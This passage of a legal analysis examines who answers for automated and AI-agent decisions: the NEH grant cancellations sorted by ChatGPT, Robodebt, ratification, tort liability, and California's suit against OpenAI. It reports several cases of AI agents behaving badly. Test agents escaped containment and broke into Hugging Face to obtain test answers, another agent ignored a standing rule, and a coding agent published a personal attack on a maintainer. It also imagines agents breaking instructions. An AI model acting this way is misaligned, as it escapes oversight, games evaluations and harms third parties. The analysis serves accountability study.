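Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and then briefly explaining. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

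ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes and for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would read literature about war. McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox was looking for reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them.

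Fox copied the answers into his lists of grants to terminate. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, did not know the answers came from ChatGPT, and later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. On March 31 Fox told him that DOGE was under "pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was a tactic to speed things up. The next day McDonald asked Fox to spare any grant whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE drafted the termination notices, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside NEH. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

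McMahon found the terminations unlawful on three grounds. They penalised grantees for their perceived viewpoints, which violated the First Amendment. They used race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics to select grants for termination, which violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. They were also ultra vires, because DOGE's officials had no statutory authority to choose which NEH grants to end.

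To succeed on their ultra vires claim, the grantees had to show that no statute barred a court from reviewing the terminations, that they had no other adequate way to challenge DOGE, and that DOGE had plainly exceeded its powers. On the last point, Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants. The government relied on the president's executive orders, but an executive order cannot create a power that Congress has withheld. The orders also gave DOGE only an advisory role, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

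McDonald testified that he had been the final decider. If that were true, the official whom Congress chose would have made the decision, however badly. McMahon did not believe his testimony, because he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and his own email had left the choice to Fox. In her view, he had decided only to let DOGE use his name.

The ruling could be overturned on appeal. The Supreme Court said in 2025 that this kind of ultra vires claim requires an act that a statute specifically prohibits, but McMahon relied mostly on DOGE's lack of any authority. She also accepted that the sections requiring the council's advice are about awarding grants, not ending them. An appeals court might also think that a trial was needed to decide whether McDonald was telling the truth. The government's broadest argument is that grants are contracts, so the whole dispute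 belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims for money against the government.

In late June NEH offered to reinstate the grants, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026). The government still appealed on July 6. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* covers the case up to August and mentions no stay of the ruling. The associations have their own appeal over NEH's closed offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*.

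### What the ruling means for software

The terminations were ultra vires because Fox and Cavanaugh lacked the authority to make them, and would have been so even if the two officials had read every application with care and never opened ChatGPT. The court did not hold that software may never decide whether to end a grant, and it did not need to. If McDonald had typed the same prompt and decided for himself to follow the answers, the reasoning about DOGE would not have applied, though the grantees could still have claimed discrimination.

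McDonald might have lacked the power too. McMahon read the statute as not allowing anyone to cancel grants wholesale because a new administration disagrees with earlier choices. A federal judge in Massachusetts has also ruled that the administration cannot end existing grants solely because of the president's current priorities, and Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling* reports that she refused to suspend her judgment. An agency that wants an AI agent to review its grants therefore needs to check its own head's legal powers before considering what the agent may do.

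ChatGPT mattered more to the discrimination claim. Officials had adopted its answers, and McMahon wrote that AI-generated classifications become the government's own, for constitutional purposes, when it adopts them as part of its official actions. The government therefore could not blame the software for sorting grants by race or religion, which fits the view of software as a tool.

Her reasoning does not fully cover an AI agent that acts by itself. Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into a list, so a person had adopted them before any grantee received a notice. An agent with access to the agency's email could have sent the notices without anyone adopting its answers first. A court would probably still treat those notices as the government's, but it would have to rely on the government's having deployed the agent rather than on adoption.

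The grantees also needed evidence of who had made the decision. In July 2025, before they had seen DOGE's files, McMahon thought their ultra vires claim was unlikely to succeed. The government later produced 27 documents as its official record, and none of them mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered a proper search, the government handed over about 3,700 more, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. People who challenge an automated decision without that kind of search may never find out that software was involved.

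### Undoing thousands of decisions

McMahon declared that the terminations had no legal effect. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices, tell every affected grantee about the ruling and stop using the terminations as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. She did not order it to pay the grants, because a claim for money owed under a grant agreement may have to go to the Court of Federal Claims. In August, a federal appeals court similarly blocked a freeze on thousands of grants but said that agencies could not be made to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

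One ruling covered about 1,400 grantees because McMahon let some of them sue on behalf of the rest. The government objected that a judge would have to examine each grant to see whether it concerned DEI. She replied that the label's accuracy did not matter, because the label led to termination either way. Automation should often make such group claims easier, since software tends to put everyone through the same process. An AI agent that weighs each applicant's letter separately is less uniform, but whether anyone had the power to use the agent is a question with the same answer for every applicant.

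In practice, people have to live with a void decision until a court rules, although in theory no court is needed to undo it. Lord Radcliffe, a House of Lords judge, observed in 1956 that an unlawful order "bears no brand of invalidity upon its forehead". If a council's software revokes a taxi driver's licence, the driver would be unwise to keep driving the taxi on the assumption that the revocation was void. Until somebody challenges it successfully, a void public act works much like a voidable one.

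Suppose an authority's AI agent has decided 40,000 applications for heating grants, approving 34,000 and refusing 6,000. A court then finds that the authority had no power to automate these decisions. If the court declares all the decisions void, the people who were refused get another chance, but 34,000 households will have received money without a lawful decision, and many will have already spent it on heating.

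The court could instead quash only the refusals and order the authority to reconsider them. At 20 minutes a file, that would take 2,000 hours, or a little over a year for one caseworker. Rechecking all 40,000 files would take more than 13,000 hours. Someone with the legal power to decide would have to do the work, because handing the files back to the same agent would repeat the error.

A court's third option is to leave the decisions in place for a time. Since 2022 a statute has expressly allowed courts in England and Wales to delay the effect of a quashing order or limit it to the future. American courts sometimes return a decision to an agency without setting it aside, after weighing how serious the error was against the disruption that undoing the decision would cause. A delay would give the authority time to confirm the 34,000 payments or ask the legislature for a power to automate.

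Delay is much harder to justify for penalties and debts, because people would have to keep paying demands that a court had found unlawful. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2010), the UK Supreme Court refused to delay the quashing of orders that froze the assets of suspected terrorists, because it thought a suspension would obscure the effect of its judgment. The 2022 statute gives courts more freedom to delay, but the objection still has force.

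Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much work it can take to undo automated decisions. Between 2015 and 2019 the scheme took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, even though benefits depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they were out of work and properly claiming benefits. The government demanded money back unless people could prove their real earnings, often with payslips several years old.

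Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, and the software worked as its designers intended. But the law let the government recover only debts that people owed, and averaging their income could not establish that they owed anything.

Deanna Amato challenged a demand for about A$2,750, for which the government had taken her tax refund. When officials finally used her actual earnings, they calculated a debt of A$1.48. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that the original demand was not valid. The order covered only Amato, and no court struck down all of the debts together, but the government could hardly defend the other demands. In 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts.

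By then it had collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 people, according to the judge who approved a A$112 million class settlement in 2021. The government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. Refunding everyone was simpler than working out what each person had owed, though a few people may have got back money they did owe. That seems a fair price for the government's own mistake. The refunds could not undo everything, because some people had already borrowed money or dealt with debt collectors over demands that had no legal basis.

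### Ratifying a public act

A public body may try to save a defective decision by having the right official approve it afterwards. American courts judge this approval, called ratification, by rules borrowed from agency law. In *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the commission asked the Supreme Court before the deadline to review a case it had lost. It had no authority to do so without the approval of the Solicitor General, who represents the government in that court. He approved the request more than 120 days after the deadline. The Court held that this was too late, because someone who ratifies an act must still be able to do it at the time of ratification.

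The same rule would cause problems for an agency whose AI agent files a legal claim without authority two days before a deadline. The claim is probably safe if the responsible official reads and approves it the next morning, but probably lost if the official only finds it in a log a month later.

Courts disagree about how much thought a ratification requires. In *Advanced Disposal Services East v. NLRB* (2016), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia said that the ratifying body must know what was decided and make its own "detached and considered" judgment. In *FEC v. Legi-Tech* (1996), the election commission had brought a case while its membership was unconstitutional, then reorganised itself and voted to ratify what it had done. The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, accepted that vote without examining how seriously the commissioners had reconsidered.

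Both cases concerned human decisions, and no court appears to have applied either standard to decisions made by an AI agent. An official who approved 6,000 automated refusals with one click might satisfy the Washington court. The Philadelphia standard would be harder to meet unless the official had at least seen what the agent relied on and looked at some of the files.

Nobody can ratify an act that the public body itself had no power to do, just as Ashbury's shareholders could not approve the Belgian railway. An official or board that may not delegate a decision also cannot ratify that decision after somebody else has made it. In the dockworkers' case, *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board*, Lord Justice Denning reasoned that ratification is equivalent to giving permission in advance. The board's permission would have had no legal effect if given to the port manager beforehand, so its later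 approval had none either. If a statute requires a licensing officer to decide personally, then by the same reasoning the officer could not ratify a batch of refusals that an AI agent had already issued.

The officer can still make a new decision. McMahon left NEH free to act against individual grantees on lawful grounds, but not for the reasons she had rejected or substantially similar ones. A new decision takes effect from the date it is made, so an agency that reissues a January fine in June should not charge interest from January. The person affected also gets a chance to be heard before the new decision is made, which a ratification may not provide.

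Legislatures have more power to validate unauthorised acts afterwards. Parliament used section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 to validate notices that tax computers had issued years earlier, and the US Supreme Court has long accepted that Congress can ratify official acts that it could have authorised. Congress could therefore pass a statute approving a batch of fines that an agency's software had no power to issue, but it could not ratify terminations that discriminated by race or viewpoint, because it could never have authorised them.

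## Who answers for harm done outside instructions

A company can return chairs it didn't want, and a public body can withdraw an unlawful refusal, but some unauthorised acts harm people. Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to run the heating in a block of flats and tells it to cut the energy bill but leave the pumps on. On a freezing night the agent switches off a pump anyway, a pipe freezes and bursts, and water ruins the stock of the shop downstairs.

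The company can show that it never authorised the act that harmed the shopkeeper. That might be enough in a contract dispute, but the shopkeeper made no deal and did not rely on anyone's authority. If the company escaped liability because its instructions were broken, any employer could avoid paying for accidents by forbidding the conduct that causes them.

In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), an English bus company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but one of them pulled across the road to block a rival. The company still had to pay for the damage because the driver was doing the job it employed him to do, even though he did it badly.

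### What employers pay for

The American rule, in section 7.07 of the Restatement, is that an employer is liable for a tort (a wrongful act for which the law gives a remedy) that an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope covers assigned work and any course of conduct subject to the employer's control. The injured person does not have to show that the employer did anything wrong.

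The rule has an exception for an "independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If a human caretaker had switched off the pump to save money, the company would pay for the flood even though it had forbidden him to switch it off. If he had borrowed the company's van to go to a wedding and hit a cyclist, the company probably would not pay. Lawyers call a complete departure from the job a frolic, and a small deviation, such as stopping for lunch between jobs, a detour.

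The rule also depends on control. An employer controls, or has the right to control, how the employee works. A client who hires an independent plumbing firm generally lacks that control and is not liable for the plumber's mistakes.

No court appears to have applied section 7.07 to an AI agent, and an employee has to be a person. If the software is only a tool, the company has no employee whose tort it could answer for. Treating the software as a tool hurt the company in the chair dispute, because the order counted as its own, but it may help the company here, because people who cause damage with a tool usually pay only if they were careless themselves. A company that replaced its caretaker with software might therefore escape liability for floods it would once have had to pay for.

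### Whether software can go off on its own

A court could extend section 7.07 by analogy, but it would then have to decide whether software can have an independent course of conduct. The events of July 2026 are one way to test that question.

OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of experimental models when AI agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

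On either account, the agents were still working on the task OpenAI had set. OpenAI had not asked for a break-in, but the bus company had not asked for a collision either. An employee who cheats to get a better result at work is usually still serving the employer's purposes, so the exception would probably not have covered these agents even if they had been people.

An agent that dropped its task altogether would be a harder case. Suppose the heating agent started mining cryptocurrency on the building's computers and the wiring caught fire. The mining served no purpose of the property company, so it seems to fit the wording of the frolic exception. But an employee on a frolic is acting in his private life, and the injured cyclist can sue him for it. Software has no private life and no money, so excusing the company would leave the victim with a claim against the developer at best. That is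 a good reason not to extend the exception to software.

### Three routes to compensation

The shopkeeper could try three kinds of claim. The property company is both the user, which gave the agent its task, and the deploying company, which connected the agent to the pumps. With other products, the user and the deploying company may be separate parties.

| Route | What the shopkeeper must prove | Who pays |
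|---|---|---|
| Employer-style liability (only by analogy) | The act would have been a tort if a person had done it, and it fell within the work the company gave the agent | The deploying company |
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care in choosing, instructing, supervising or building the agent, and this caused the flood | Whoever was careless, which could be the user, the deploying company or the developer |
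| Product liability | The software is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the flood | The developer, and often others in the supply chain |

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes two forms of negligence that could apply to a company that deploys an AI agent. Negligent selection means choosing an agent without reasonable checks, for instance using a general office assistant to run a boiler. Negligent supervision means failing to monitor or control the agent, for instance by having no alarm for a stopped pump. If the agent hands part of the job to another AI agent, Gabison and Xian think the company is more likely to face a claim for negligent supervision than for negligent selection.

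A company that chose a well-regarded product, gave clear instructions and monitored it sensibly may owe the shopkeeper nothing. For the company to be liable, the harm must also have been foreseeable. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that neither the user nor the developer can predict the exact steps an agent will take. One possible answer, which Yao cites from the legal scholar Anat Lior, is for courts to ask whether this general kind of failure was foreseeable. Since the PocketOS deletion, few companies could plausibly claim not to know that an agent might ignore a standing rule.

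Product liability concerns defects in the software rather than the company's conduct. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. The shopkeeper would probably allege a defective design, and in many states would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the flood. An obvious alternative is to require approval before the agent can switch off equipment in freezing weather. This test resembles the one for negligence, although people often describe product liability as liability without fault.

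Courts developed these rules for physical goods, and it can be unclear whether they cover software, which has features of both a product and a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over the app's design proceed. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), Florida's attorney general has since used a similar theory against OpenAI. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. Product liability usually covers injuries and damaged property, such as the shop's stock, but not purely financial losses.

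Gabison and Xian explain the argument for making developers pay without proof of carelessness, which is that users often cannot tell whether an agent has a defect and could not fix one if they found it. But developers don't know how customers will use their software, and the developer of the heating agent has probably never seen this building's pipes. The company and the developer can share the cost by contract, but that would not limit the shopkeeper's claim because, as Frankfurt Kurnit points out, such contracts do not bind consumers or regulators.

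### Judging agents that have no intentions

Some laws require proof of what a person intended. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that laws against hacking are badly suited to AI agents because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires a person to gain access intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to break into Hugging Face.

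In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so rules that depend on intention could let the people behind the programs escape liability. They propose using objective standards, which the law already applies to people in many situations. A court can presume that someone intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, or it can ignore intention and ask whether the conduct met a standard such as reasonable care. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the software would have to meet these standards.

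Ayres and Balkin add that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. This would close the gap in the tool view. A court would ask whether a careful caretaker would have switched off the pump that night. If not, the court could make the property company pay, just as if a caretaker had switched it off.

However, an objective standard for the agent's conduct does not determine how to divide liability between the company, which connected the agent to the pumps, and the developer, which built it without an approval step. Proof that the agent fell below the standard of a careful caretaker does not establish which of these choices mattered more. Yao similarly criticizes arguments from general foreseeability, which can show that somebody owed a duty of care but not how to divide the fault.

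### Control, authorisation and deviation

Yao's own framework tries to solve the problem of dividing fault. It starts from the agent's log, the timestamped record of instructions, actions and approvals. A court would find the step that caused the harm and ask four questions about it:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
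3. Was the step within the agent's permissions and declared capabilities?
4. Was it a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

The agent caused the flood by switching off a pump to save energy, which was its authorised goal. Yao would therefore treat the shutdown as the agent's choice of method and compare the agent to an independent contractor. A user who set only the goal would not automatically be liable for the method. Liability would fall mainly on the developer or deployer that let the agent take such a step without limits or confirmation.

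If nothing in the log connected the harmful step to the goal, as with the cryptocurrency mining, Yao would call the step "autonomous drift" and treat it as a frolic. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. If the user had controlled the software step by step, the ordinary rules for defective products would apply.

A single incident can fall into more than one category. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its contribution to his project was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to fix bugs and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the post about the maintainer. Yao would treat the coding and blogging as authorised but the personal attack as a move towards drift. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly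 given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs. The developer might be primarily liable if the software could publish damaging claims without review.

The contractor comparison rewards vague instructions. A property company that carefully specifies how to run each pump looks like an employer, while one that writes "cut the bill, do whatever works" looks like a client and may pay less. The law can excuse a plumbing firm's client because the victim can sue the firm. The victim can't sue an AI agent, and the property company chose to give it control of the pumps. Yao partly meets this objection by increasing the user's share of the fault if the user knowingly gave the agent blanket authority, but a user who never thought about the risks would still bear a smaller share than one who did.

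The framework adds little in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI built the models, set the task, ran the agents and kept the logs, so every category identifies the same company.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

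AB 316 does not make anyone liable, so the shopkeeper would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The statute also leaves other defences available. The property company could present evidence that the pipe would have burst anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the failure, or that someone else was partly to blame. For example, the developer might have removed an approval step in an update, or the shopkeeper might have ignored a leak for hours.

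A company barred from arguing that the agent acted by itself may still argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent would do, and a jury might see little difference between the two. To make the second argument, though, the company at least has to show what it knew and what precautions it took.

### The FTC chairman's position

Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson has rejected the same excuse. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" He wants the FTC to use its existing powers before anyone considers new laws. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson also said in the speech that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the audit trails later showed it following its instructions.

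That describes an agent given a careless instruction better than one that breaks a clear rule, as the PocketOS agent did. As Brinsa notes, it is also only one official's view of the law, and no rule or court decision supports it.

Ferguson's record suggests he would not hold developers responsible for everything. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. He objected to penalising a provider merely because others could use its product to deceive. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025. That reasoning would not help OpenAI much in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

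### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

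California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it ran these tests. The state says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

The state is suing under two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The case is about what OpenAI itself did, so it most resembles a claim for negligent supervision. The state does not have to show that the agents were like employees or that the models were defective products.

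*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. This response could help OpenAI if other labs took similar precautions, because common practice is some evidence of reasonable care. But OpenAI would struggle to call the problem unforeseeable if every lab had identified it.

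Much will depend on records that OpenAI holds. California complains that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Yao expects this conflict of interest, because the party most likely to be liable often controls the logs. If that party fails to keep proper records, Yao would let courts assume that the missing evidence was against it.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and return any money it improperly obtained. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court instead counted each misleading statement or each person misled.

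The case is at an early stage, and no ruling appears to have been issued. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), from November 23, describes Bonta's public comments but no action by the court. Four advocacy groups are seeking court orders in a separate case under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as defendants, as well as OpenAI.

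Neither suit would compensate Hugging Face for the cost of dealing with the break-in. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim, and its best option looks like negligence. Product liability is a poor fit because the models were experimental and not on sale, and a claim based on employer liability would require a court to treat software as an employee for the first time.
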